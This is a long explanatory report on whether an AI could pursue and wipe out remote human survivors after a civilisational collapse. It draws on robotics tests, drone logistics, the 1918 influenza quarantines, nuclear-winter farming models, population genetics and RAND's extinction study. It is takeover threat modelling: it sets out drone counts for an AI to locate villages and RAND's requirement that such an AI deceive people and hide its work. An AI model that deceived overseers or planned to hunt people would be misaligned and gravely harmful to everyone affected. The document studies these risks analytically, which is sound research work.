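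TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* says in its headline that the arms could replace up to 80% of human workload. TechRepublic reports more cautiously that one Meta worker thought a successful cabling system could eventually remove up to 80% of the work in some roles. Even if he is right, someone would have to do the rest. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, said there had been many pilots and demonstrations "but no provable working solution".

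Older chips run longer between memory errors, and the GB300 problem gives an AI another reason to prefer them. The AI could choose servers with simple, widely spaced cables, or run a site until the cables needed maintenance and then abandon it. Either approach would work for a while but wouldn't help it build a new data centre.

### How many humanoids there are

A humanoid robot could, in principle, use the tools, stairs and ladders that people left behind. Cotra said in her conversation with Lee that she understood companies were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and she used 10,000 a year as a rough figure. Prices in the Epoch AI review range from $13,500 for a Unitree G1 to $130,000 for Figure's robot.

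The number of robots at work depends on both annual production and how long each robot lasts. If companies made 10,000 a year and each worked for three years, the number would level off at 30,000. If each broke for good after a week, fewer than 200 would be working at any time. Few figures have been published on how long humanoids last in daily use. Lee describes a prototype as a machine that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days.

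Cotra asked whether it would be fair to extrapolate from production that doubled every year, once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough. At that rate, companies starting from 10,000 humanoids a year would have built about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. Lee accepted that manufacturing and costs follow fairly predictable curves once they get going, but he doubted that repairs would. His example was a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow grinds down.

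Lee's favourite precedent is Starship, a company whose wheeled delivery robots carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years ago he thought they worked well and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still far from everywhere. He suspects the causes are maintenance labour, the engineering needed to make the robots reliable, and thin profits.

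He also thinks humanoids will remain a poor purchase for most jobs, because a simpler machine can do most of the work if a person sets a box of parts beside it. If companies agree, they will mostly buy arms bolted to factory floors and carts that only run in warehouses. A collapse would then leave an AI with many robots, but few that could move to where it needed them.

### Experiments with a robot dog

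Robots are useful to an AI only if it can operate them, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested this. In August 2025 it divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot. Only one team could use Claude. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes three stages: fetching a beach ball with the manufacturer's controller, fetching it with a program the team wrote, and having the robot find and fetch it by itself.

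The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, where the other team followed bad advice from the internet until the organisers gave them a hint. Neither robot fetched the ball by itself. The team with Claude had trained its program to recognise green balls, and the robot initially had trouble distinguishing the ball from green artificial grass.

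Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, couldn't do the work alone. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report a second phase with a newer model, Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the opening instruction and approved commands, but gave no other help. In three trials, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361. Opus 4.7 still couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back.

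This is good evidence that an AI can now get an unfamiliar robot running quickly, a skill it would need if it salvaged machines from many makers. It is weak evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate of only 37% would still succeed in all three trials about 5% of the time. Anthropic was also testing its own product on a lighthearted task in a warehouse, with a working robot and someone there to switch it off. The company stresses that it compared only two teams over a single day.

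*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results from a broader set of tests, in which models from several companies operated simulated and real robots in different ways. Models that directly controlled a simulated arm completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. No model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. The researchers had paused the simulation while waiting for the models' responses. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced roughly one every three or four seconds.

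The language models did much better when they worked through a pretrained controller, a separate program that turns simple orders into joint movements. On familiar tasks, the controller still did better without a language model overseeing it. But on three new tasks that the controller could not do at all, Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, succeeded a significant part of the time. Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten robot arm tasks also rose from 6% to 32% when it had a small tool that let it move a marker over the camera image and ask what was there and how far away it was.

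In the tests with a real robot dog, every model failed to steer it through one lap of an office corridor using the camera alone. Some missed the turning, or turned and later headed back the way they had come. One drove the dog into a small bin and dragged it along. Another saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door.

An AI searching abandoned buildings for chips would need to remember where it had been. Mining trucks already do something similar with maps and satellite positioning, so the weakness is in general models using a camera, not in all robots. Berman and colleagues also found that models are improving quickly but unevenly. On simulated navigation tasks with a pretrained controller, three successive versions of Claude Opus scored about the same, and then Mythos Preview did clearly better. Newer models may do better still.

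### Hands or software

People disagree about why present robots are limited. Cotra leans towards thinking that software holds them back more than their bodies do, as it did with self-driving cars. Lee emphasises hands, since a human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Dancing impresses people but is comparatively easy for a machine.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made a stronger version of Lee's argument. As Collier summarises it in the same conversation, human touch is so complicated that engineers lack sensors to record the signals a robot might learn from. She also gives the usual answer, that machines can use different senses. For example, self-driving cars have cameras that see less well than human eyes, so they also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

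Brooks would predict that delicate jobs need touch, but recent results count against this. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the man who set a well-known series of tasks for household robots said he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots built by Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

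To train the software, a person first performs the task hundreds of times by controlling a robot remotely, and the software learns from the recordings. So for every task that a robot learns this way, a person has already shown that its hands are good enough. Similarly, people with a controller could make the robot dog nudge the ball home, but the AI couldn't do it with the same body.

This supports Cotra's view for the tasks people have tried. It doesn't show whether robots could do jobs that even a skilled operator might not manage through a gripper, such as routing cables in a cramped rack. It also doesn't resolve Lee's other complaint, that robots wear out, because even a perfect program would not stop an elbow motor from grinding down.

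After a collapse, it would matter a great deal whether robots are limited mainly by software or by hardware. If software is the main limit, an AI that learned a better way to grip could copy it to every robot within reach with almost no effort. If the limit is hands or motors, the AI would need workshops, materials and new parts before any of its robots improved. Without people to demonstrate repairs, it would also have to find another way to get hundreds of examples of each one. It might practise in simulation, or learn from its own failures if it could cope with the breakages.

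The tests that would settle the dispute are expensive. itcanthink points out in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that a robot test needs large simulations or real machines, and that somebody has to put everything back in place after each attempt. Cotra would like to see a graph of how fast robotic hands improve, and to know whether $100 million could buy a great one today. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their price and how easily people can repair them.

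### Robot fighters and their supplies

There are far more armed drones than humanoid robots. Ukrainian officials say their country makes millions a year. Most are small, cheap aircraft that fly only once. A pilot usually steers each one over a radio link or a thin optical fibre, though software can sometimes keep it on course for the last part of the flight. The pilots depend on people who charge batteries, fit parts and drive supplies to the front, and on factories that rely heavily on imported motors, magnets and electronics.

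Output on this scale depends on a working industry, so it doesn't show what would remain after that industry collapsed. An army that uses two million drones a year gets through about 5,500 a day. An AI that captured a million drones could keep up that rate for six months.

So far, people also remain involved when a language model directs drones. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* describes an unsuccessful proposal for Claude to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a fleet. People would have chosen the targets and could have shut the system down. Anthropic says current models aren't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tests models on the much simpler job of using a flying drone to find and follow something.

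All mobile machines need regular supplies. The endurance figures in the first three rows below come from Rivière and Denain, and the other entries are rough estimates.

| Machine | Runs for | What it needs besides energy |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | Up to 2 hours | A charger nearby, joints and motors |
| Wheeled robot | 10 to 20 hours | Fairly smooth ground, help when stuck |
| Long-endurance flying drone | About 2 hours | Battery packs, propellers, a landing place |
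| Small armed drone | Minutes | A pilot or guidance software, and a replacement after each attack |
| Mining truck | Up to about a day | Roads, tyres, mechanics |

Most robots also need a link to a pilot, a central computer or positioning satellites. Those satellites would become less accurate over weeks and months if ground stations stopped correcting their clocks and orbits. A robot could carry its own AI instead, but the extra chips would drain its battery faster.

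### Covering thinly settled country

To threaten remote communities, an AI would have to operate far from its power stations. One example is using drones to search a region of 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. If a drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour for two hours and can see a strip one kilometre wide, it covers 120 square kilometres per flight, of which perhaps 60 are new ground because it also has to travel to its search area and back. The example also assumes that each drone makes four flights a day, uses one kilowatt-hour per flight, needs a repair every 50 flights and is beyond repair after 500.

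| | Whole region seen daily | Whole region seen weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per day | 1,700 | 240 |
| Drones in service | 420 | 60 |
| Average power | 70 kW | 10 kW |
| Repairs per day | 33 | 5 |
| Replacement drones per year | 1,200 | 170 |

This estimate is meaningful only to an order of magnitude, since bad weather or rougher landings could easily multiply the losses. About 1,000 solar panels, at the average of 70 watts each used earlier, would power the daily flights, so electricity is clearly not the main difficulty. Repairs and replacements are harder, because present robots can't do that work unaided and salvaged drones would run out.

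A village with fields doesn't move, so the AI could find it with one complete survey, which 60 drones could finish in a week. It might then repeat the survey once a year. Watching all the world's land outside Antarctica every day would take more than half a million drones and about 1.6 million replacements a year. Today's industry could build that many, but an outpost that relies on scrap could not.

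Sending machines over the ground would be much harder than observing from the air. A robot that walks five kilometres an hour and has a two-hour battery can go only five kilometres from its charger and still return. To reach every point in the region, the AI would need about 1,500 charging stations. If each broke down once a year, the AI would have to repair about four a day, often many kilometres from the nearest workshop. Trucks could carry the robots instead, as long as there was fuel and people or machines cleared fallen trees from the roads.

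A small surviving AI might therefore have a remote community's exact location but no practical way to hold its land. It could still attack with any armed drones that remained within range, but each attack would use up machines it couldn't replace.

### Which assumptions hold today

The defender's two robots would succeed at only some of the jobs he gave them as they searched a neighbourhood for chips and panels. Robots can already travel along streets and carry things, and researchers have shown them opening doors and using lifts, usually slowly. Taking a solar panel off a roof means climbing, undoing corroded bolts and cutting cables cleanly. Tests on furniture and computer cases suggest that present robots would mostly fail at this without a person steering them.

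Robots are further from being able to repair one another. Some can keep moving with a jammed motor or a missing limb because their software adapts to the damage. That would make a robot last longer, but a person still has to replace the broken part. Until robots can reliably repair one another, they fail the replacement condition, which requires each robot to restore or build more than one other in its working life. The critic was too pessimistic in expecting every machine to stop within months, but he was right that today's robots could not maintain their numbers without people.

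Whether robots will be able to do this depends on how well their skills transfer to new settings, how long the machines last and how many general-purpose robots companies build. Software is improving too fast to confidently rule this out. But so far robots have improved within a working industry, where engineers replace broken prototypes and operators demonstrate each new skill. If a collapse came first, an AI could keep improving its software for as long as its chips lasted, but only for the robots it already had.

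## What history and disaster models show about small communities

A remote community would have to survive the collapse before a surviving AI could matter to it. Most of its problems would be the same whether software, a war or a virus had stopped the deliveries, so older disasters are useful evidence. In the first year, infection and hunger would be the main causes of death. Over a generation, people would run out of medicines and factory-made parts. Over many generations, the community might have too few members.

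### Keeping an epidemic out

In November 1918 the steamer *Talune* brought pandemic influenza from Auckland to Western Samoa. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) puts the deaths there at 19% to 22% of the population, the highest rate recorded for any country or territory in that pandemic. A shortage of food and medical help made the outbreak deadlier.

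American Samoa, a short voyage to the east, began a strict quarantine on 23 November that required everyone on an arriving ship to wait five days before landing. Influenza didn't arrive until 1920, when officials recorded no deaths from it among about 8,000 people. At Western Samoa's death rate, between 1,500 and 1,800 would have died.

McLeod and colleagues found records for 11 places in the South Pacific. They counted a quarantine as strict if officials watched all passengers and crew for at least a day before anyone could land.

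| Place | Strict quarantine | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Yes | 0 recorded |
| Tasmania | Yes | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | Yes | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Yes | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | No | 7.4 |
| Guam | No | 45 |
| Fiji | No | 52 |
| Nauru | No | 160 |
| Tahiti | No | 190 |
| Western Samoa | No | About 220 |

Nauru is a tiny, remote island, yet it lost about one person in six, so remoteness alone was a poor defence wherever ships still called. But quarantine can't explain the whole pattern, because New Zealand had no systematic border controls and far fewer deaths than Fiji. Wealth, crowding and earlier exposure to similar viruses may all have mattered. McLeod and colleagues also don't know why the places that delayed the virus had so few deaths once it arrived, though it may have become milder by then.

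Some quarantines failed because officials relied on visible symptoms. Officials in Fiji and Tahiti let passengers ashore if they looked healthy. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* reports that a health officer at Cape Nome ended the quarantine of a steamship's passengers early after seeing no symptoms, and deaths followed. People can pass on influenza a day or two before they feel ill, so a quick inspection at the dock will miss some infected passengers. *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons, finds that most countries' maritime quarantines failed, either because the virus had already landed or because infected people without symptoms got through.

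A collapse would remove most ships and aircraft, which should make quarantine easier, but it would make quarantine harder in other ways. Alaska's government knew of the influenza threat by early October 1918, while a village without a radio might learn of an epidemic from its first sick visitor. New Caledonia stayed free of influenza until 1921 largely because Australia held departing ships for seven days, and nobody would be doing that after a collapse.

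The waiting period might also fail against a designed pathogen. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes a "stealth" scenario in which an agent with a long incubation time spreads to most of humanity before causing symptoms. Five days on a ship would not reveal it, and a community that had visitors last month might already be infected.

Even an ordinary infection will probably get in eventually. Suppose 50 groups of traders or travellers reach a community each year, and each has a 1% chance of carrying a dangerous infection past the quarantine. The chance of a year without an outbreak is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The chance of ten such years in a row is less than 1%. If only five groups came each year, the ten-year chance would be about 61%.

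### Why the next epidemic can be worse

Measles needs a population of several hundred thousand to keep circulating, because it depends on a steady supply of newborns. In a village it infects everyone it can and then dies out, leaving the survivors immune. Children born afterwards have no immunity, so after several decades without the disease, most of the village can catch it at the same time, including the adults who would normally nurse the sick and bring in the harvest.

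Measles returned to the Faroe Islands in 1846 after an absence of 65 years. About 6,000 of the fewer than 8,000 islanders fell ill, though old people who had caught it in 1781 did not. Most patients recovered. The islanders had support from Denmark, which sent two doctors, but a community living after a collapse would have no such help.

Contact between Europe and the Americas was far deadlier. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population. Conquest, forced labour and hunger accompanied the diseases, so the figure can't fairly be used to predict deaths in a village that meets a trader. He also thinks a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, since it would have to reach almost everyone and kill nearly all of them.

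A community that cut itself off today would start with an advantage over those groups because most of its adults would have had vaccines or childhood infections, but their grandchildren would have had neither. Strict isolation therefore protects best in the first years, when epidemics are most likely to be spreading among displaced people, but leaves the community at greater risk later.

### Farming without deliveries

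Whether people could grow enough food depends first on how they farm now. For *No Place to Hide?* (2026), Jehn, Rössler and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on what makes places resilient to global catastrophes. They report that regions using little fertiliser or pesticide should produce about as much food as before if infrastructure fails. Many smallholders already farm this way. Cities, by contrast, would quickly become "death traps" because they depend on daily food deliveries.

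At New Zealand's wheat yield of 9.9 tonnes a hectare, 150 people eating the average New Zealander's 8,686 kilojoules a day could get all their energy from about 3.4 hectares. The yield and diet figures come from *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (Wilson, Payne and Boyd, 2023). Without artificial fertiliser, pesticides and modern seed, a decent harvest would be 1.5 tonnes a hectare, and farmers would have to keep perhaps 0.15 tonnes of that as seed. The same 150 people would then need 25 hectares, plus land for other crops, animals and resting the soil.

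That is manageable for people who already have fields and animals and are used to working them. It would be very hard for a group that arrived in autumn knowing farming only from books. A year's food for 150 people is about 35 tonnes of wheat, which would fill a single garage and would have to be kept dry and free of rats. A store of that size would let beginners survive one bad harvest and learn from it.

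### Farming under a darkened sky

The land would produce less if the collapse included a nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years. In the best-known famine model, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, Xia and colleagues (2022) estimate that over 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and over 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan.

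The model first simulates how six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would change temperature, rain and sunlight. A crop model then estimates harvests of maize, rice, soya and wheat, and a fishery model estimates the catch at sea. The final step estimates how many people each country could feed at the end of the second year, assuming that countries have stopped trading food and used up their stores. With 150 million tonnes of soot, the crops provide about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years. The climate takes about a decade to recover.

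The early stages are uncertain. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a rival team expects much less soot to form and spread. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds the most uncertainty in the first and last steps of the chain, how cities burn and how people respond, with errors accumulating in between. It also leaves out radioactive fallout, which could matter a great deal to a village downwind of a target.

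Where a community lives makes an enormous difference. In a summary of their research on island refuges, Boyd and Wilson combined Xia's harvest losses with estimates of the food each country produces. They treated 2,200 kilocalories per person per day as enough to survive without losing weight. Of 38 island nations, only five stayed above this level with the most soot. (Their figures come from a preprint. They updated some of them for the journal version but kept the main conclusions.)

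The last column below adds a calculation for a village, assuming its harvests fall as much as its country's. If harvests fall by a fraction *r*, the village will have enough food only if it normally grows at least 1/(1 − *r*) times what it eats.

| Country | Normal output (kcal per person per day) | Output with 150 million tonnes of soot | Fall | Normal harvest a village would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
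| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 4% | 1.04 times its own needs |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 13% | 1.2 times |
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 27% | 1.4 times |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 58% | 2.4 times |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 70% | 3.3 times |

In the United States the modelled fall is 98.9%, so a village could feed itself only if it grew about 90 times what it ate in normal years, and no amount of skill would make up the difference. The homesteads that American survivalists recommend would fail in this scenario without several years of stored food, while the cold might barely affect an ordinary village in Vanuatu. Jehn and colleagues also mention Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands as places where people could keep up traditional ways of life.

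Other foods might help. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that people could assemble adequate diets from foods that need little sunlight, but only if an effective response quickly expanded production. A coastal village might gather seaweed, but it could not build a factory to make protein from natural gas.

### New Zealand's imports

New Zealand appears on most lists of refuges, and its food exports alone contain almost four times the energy its people eat. But most of those exports are dairy products, which depend on imported diesel and fertiliser, daily lorry collections and large factories.

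Wilson and colleagues therefore looked at crops that can stand frost and need less processing. They used linear programming, an optimization method, to find the combination that would give everyone enough energy and protein from the smallest area of land. It was wheat and carrots. At present, though, New Zealand grows too few frost-resistant crops to feed its people. The shortfall would be 26% if trade stopped and the climate stayed the same, and 71% if harvests also fell by 61%. The country could plant more of these crops or keep eating meat and milk from grass-fed animals, so the figures show how much it would have to change rather than predict famine.

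Boyd and Wilson disagree with the philosopher Toby Ord, who found it hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't survive with most of its technology intact. They think running out of refined fuel and irreplaceable components could push the country back to eighteenth-century farming, without industry or computers. That would be a disaster for the country, but a small community would have much less to lose if it really did live at that level already.

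### What a self-sufficient community still buys

The Old Order Amish, Christian communities in North America that stay off the public electricity grid, seem better placed than most to survive a collapse, but they still depend on outside goods and services. A typical church district has around 30 families, with horses, large gardens and long practice at working together. However, many Amish farms burn diesel to cool their milk and propane to run refrigerators. Families buy cloth, steel, salt and jar lids from ordinary suppliers and go to hospital when they are seriously ill. Many Amish now earn their living in workshops or construction rather than farming.

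The table lists the main things that such a district, or an off-grid farm, gets from outside. The substitutes and durations are rough estimates.

| Need | Where it comes from now | What could replace it | How long that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | Shops | Seawater, brine springs or a large store | Indefinitely by the sea; inland, until the store ran out |
| Metal tools | Shops and factories | A smith with charcoal and scrap | Generations |
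| Seed | Seed companies, often hybrids | Varieties that breed true, saved each year | Indefinitely, unless a whole harvest failed |
| Fuel | Diesel and propane | Horses and firewood | As long as the woodland regrew |
| Solar power | Factories | Salvaged parts | 10 to 15 years, or longer with good salvage |
| Medicine | Hospitals and pharmacies | Hygiene, a midwife, a few herbs | Weeks to a few years for most drugs |
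| Protection | Police and courts | A watch and agreements with neighbours | As long as the neighbours kept to them |

Salt is a smaller problem than it seems. If 150 people each eat five grams a day, they need about 270 kilograms a year, plus more to preserve meat and keep their animals healthy. Metal might be easier to get than it was in the eighteenth century, since one abandoned car contains roughly a tonne of steel, enough for several hundred hoes. Survivors and a surviving AI would both depend on scrap, but a car is far easier to turn into hoes than into chips.

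Hybrid seed is more dangerous because the problem isn't obvious right away. Seed saved from a hybrid crop will grow, but the plants vary and usually yield less. Farmers who have bought seed every spring might discover this only in their second year, after they have eaten their other food.

Medicine has no good substitute. People with type 1 diabetes die within weeks of running out of insulin. The community as a whole could outlive such losses, but only if enough children grew up. The replacement condition that applied to robots applies to people too. If *f* is the average number of births per woman and *s* is the share of children who reach adulthood, a community avoids shrinking only if

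*f* × *s* ≥ 2,

counting roughly equal numbers of girls and boys. Before modern medicine about half of all children died before adulthood, so women needed four births each just to keep numbers level. Amish women have about six on average, which would still be enough. A group of couples who each had two children would halve in size every generation. Survivors who understood germs and boiled their water would probably lose fewer children than their ancestors did, even with an empty medicine cupboard.

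### Strangers and neighbours

Displaced people would be the most urgent of these problems and probably the shortest-lived. A district of 150 people with a third more food than it needed could feed 50 newcomers, or one in 400 people from a town of 20,000. Within a year most people without food would have died or found some elsewhere, but a single raid that took the seed corn could still ruin the community. The Amish would also be constrained by their faith, which forbids violence even in self-defence.

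A small community that treated every stranger as a threat would also turn away nurses and blacksmiths it needs. Jehn and colleagues cite historical research finding that societies with wide political participation and shared authority tended to do better in the cold decades after 536. That evidence is about whole societies and shows only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that shutting out strangers is the best preparation.

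### How many people are enough

A community that can feed itself may still be too small to survive. Biologists use the term minimum viable population for the smallest group that has a good chance, often 95%, of surviving for a chosen period. Published figures range from a few dozen to several thousand, mainly because researchers consider different periods and dangers.

*Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* describes a simulation of a Mars settlement that produced one of the lowest estimates, 22 people. The settlement counted as a success if, over 28 years, it kept at least ten members or soon recovered to that number. That tests survival for only one generation. A village of 22 might well last that long and then fail through bad luck with births. If only five children born in one decade survived to adulthood, there would be a 6% chance that all five were the same sex.

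Larger figures come from genetics. In a small closed group everyone is soon related, and children are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents. The measure that matters is effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. After *t* generations, the share of the original variety that remains is about

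(1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))^*t*.

The table uses generations of 25 years.

| Effective size | Variety left after 250 years | Variety left after 1,000 years | Years until the average child is as inbred as a child of first cousins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78% | 36% | 65 |
| 50 | 90% | 67% | 160 |
| 100 | 95% | 82% | 320 |
| 500 | 99% | 96% | 1,600 |

*Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, describes the usual rule of thumb, which dates from 1980. Under this rule, a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harm from inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep the ability to adapt in the long term. Some biologists want to double both numbers, and others think the originals are sufficient.

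Effective size is smaller than the headcount because children and old people aren't having babies and some families are much larger than others. If it is about a third of the headcount, the two thresholds mean 150 and 1,500 people, or 300 and 3,000 under the stricter rule. Most of the spread between hundreds and thousands exists because the lower numbers apply to the next few generations and the higher ones to the next few thousand years.

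A group below the threshold would not die out by a predictable date. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* simulated Neanderthal populations using figures for inbreeding in modern humans, and even with the highest figure, inbreeding alone had a relatively small effect. The study then combined inbreeding with chance and with Allee effects, which are the extra difficulties small groups have with things like finding mates. An epidemic or the loss of a boat is a greater danger to a village of 150 than inbreeding is.

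Having neighbours matters more than any adjustment to the rule. Ten villages of 150 people, each with an effective size of 50, have a combined effective size of about 500 if their people regularly intermarry. A few people moving to each village every generation would be enough to keep most of the shared genetic variety in circulation. Each newcomer could also carry an infection, but a village can quarantine one new spouse every five years much more easily than the visitors to a weekly market.

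Neighbouring villages also help preserve skills. Suppose a village depends on 30 skills, such as smithing, midwifery and saving seed, and an epidemic kills a fifth of its people, as influenza did in Western Samoa. If one person has each skill and deaths are random, the village is almost certain to lose at least one skill. If three people have each skill, the chance falls to about 21%. A village of 150 could train three people in each skill by having its adults learn more than one trade. If it lost all its smiths, it could send an apprentice to a neighbouring village that still had a smith.

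### Islands that lasted and islands that emptied

Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, is about 2,400 kilometres from its nearest inhabited neighbour. A Scottish corporal named William Glass stayed there with his family when a British garrison left in 1817. The settlement nearly failed more than once. In 1885 it lost 15 men, most of its able-bodied adults, when their boat disappeared on the way to meet a passing ship. In 1961 a volcanic eruption forced all of the roughly 260 islanders to move to Britain, but most chose to return two years later. The islanders descend from very few founders and have unusually high rates of asthma, but the community is now more than 200 years old.

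People lived on St Kilda, about 65 kilometres west of the Outer Hebrides in Scotland, for far longer, probably 2,000 years. Its population was never much above 200. In 1727 smallpox killed most of the islanders. Three men and eight boys escaped because they had gone to a sea stack to catch birds and spent the winter stranded there. The island's owner then sent new families from elsewhere. Two centuries later the young people were leaving for the mainland, and in 1930 the last 36 inhabitants asked the government to evacuate them.

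Tristan and St Kilda both had well below 500 people, so size doesn't explain why Tristan lasted and St Kilda emptied. Newcomers saved both communities. Women from St Helena joined the men on Tristan in 1827, and shipwrecked sailors settled there later. St Kilda could not have recovered from smallpox without the replacement families. Its people finally left because they could live better elsewhere. If a collapse had removed that option, they might have stayed and managed, or dwindled until nobody could row the boats.

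Neither island was as isolated as a community would be after a collapse. Tristan's settlers traded potatoes and meat with passing ships for flour and tools. St Kilda's owner sent a steward with supplies and took feathers and oil as rent. Easter Island's people were isolated for longer, surviving about 500 years, or some 20 generations, without metal or outside help. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) cites places like Easter Island as examples and says people survived there for thousands of years, but archaeologists now mostly date the island's settlement to around 1200. The islanders numbered in the thousands and had learned as children how to live there.

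Easter Island's society had lasted for centuries, but after Europeans arrived it almost disappeared in 15 years. Slave raiders from Peru took about 1,500 islanders in 1862 and 1863. The few who came home brought smallpox, and by 1877 only 111 people were left. Unlike the other dangers described here, the raiders went looking for people. In 1918 a five-day wait was enough to stop influenza because the virus could not change its route in response. Soot in the upper atmosphere would not drift towards the valleys that still had a harvest. Records of epidemics and famines are therefore reasonable evidence about surviving a collapse, but very poor evidence about surviving an AI that pursued the survivors.

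## Scenario studies and expert forecasts

No AI has pursued the survivors of a collapse, so researchers have no cases to study. They have instead worked out what such a pursuit would require, written detailed stories about it and asked forecasters how likely it is. Anyone can check a calculation of how many people a disease would leave alive, but nobody will know for decades whether a forecast for 2100 was right.

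### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for a counterexample, since a single sound one would prove them wrong. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, regardless of whether it would want to, and didn't count a collapse that left survivors.

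The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The smoke would also be less severe than the ash from the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The famine models suggest that billions might still starve.

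They were less sure about disease. They couldn't determine whether an AI-made pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out.

The third method came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", though the report found an AI's role in it unclear.

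Remoteness gives some protection against bombs and infection but none against a planet that is too hot everywhere. However, an AI that chose to overheat the planet would need a large chemical industry to run for years while it hid the factories' purpose, so it couldn't begin by causing a collapse.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods:

1. The objective of killing everyone.
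2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.
4. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to hide what it was doing.

Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of the four requirements would fail, though someone might build one that met them all, perhaps unintentionally. AI Impacts also centred its argument on the third requirement. RAND reached it differently, by asking what would be left to do after most people had died.

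The first requirement is the most open to dispute. RAND is probably right that nobody would carry out these three plans by accident. But the study doesn't cover an AI whose growing industry made the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, which would not require any intent to kill people.

The four requirements are also less of an obstacle than they look, because an AI able to run power stations and chip factories by itself would probably be good at deceiving people and controlling machines too. If each requirement had a 50% chance of being met, an AI would meet all four about 6% of the time if they were unrelated, and more often if they tend to be met together.

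### One survivor in ten thousand

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If a disease infected all of them and killed 99.99%, about 820,000 would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Something else would have to kill more than 99% of the survivors to bring their number below 5,000.

What those 820,000 people could do would depend on why they had survived. If everyone caught the disease and a few people happened to survive it, the survivors would be scattered almost at random. A village of 150 would have a 1.5% chance of containing a survivor. A city of ten million would have about 1,000. They would have plenty of tinned food but very few farmers. Most would be strangers to one another, so they would not yet be a community, though they might find each other and start again.

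If the survivors had instead never caught the disease, most would be living in places it hadn't reached. The same 820,000 people would make up almost 5,500 villages of 150, with their families, fields and midwives. For a remote community, how far a disease spreads therefore matters much more than its death rate. Five days of quarantine kept influenza out of American Samoa, and would have worked just as well if the disease had killed everyone who caught it.

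This is why RAND thinks an AI would have to take follow-up action. Vermeer expects communities to isolate themselves when they hear of a disease that could cause human extinction, and the AI would then have to infect them or kill them another way. By then, the people who run its power stations would be dying or dead. According to The Sociable, the report says "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". The AI would have to search mountains and islands for survivors, using machines it couldn't replace unless it had already automated its industry.

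RAND also considered how the remaining work might be made easier. An AI could combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons on surviving population centres, so that no single method had to kill nearly everyone. Nuclear strikes would threaten a surviving city much more than thousands of scattered villages. RAND also warns that a small population large enough to recover might still die out later, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. This could happen without any further action by the AI.

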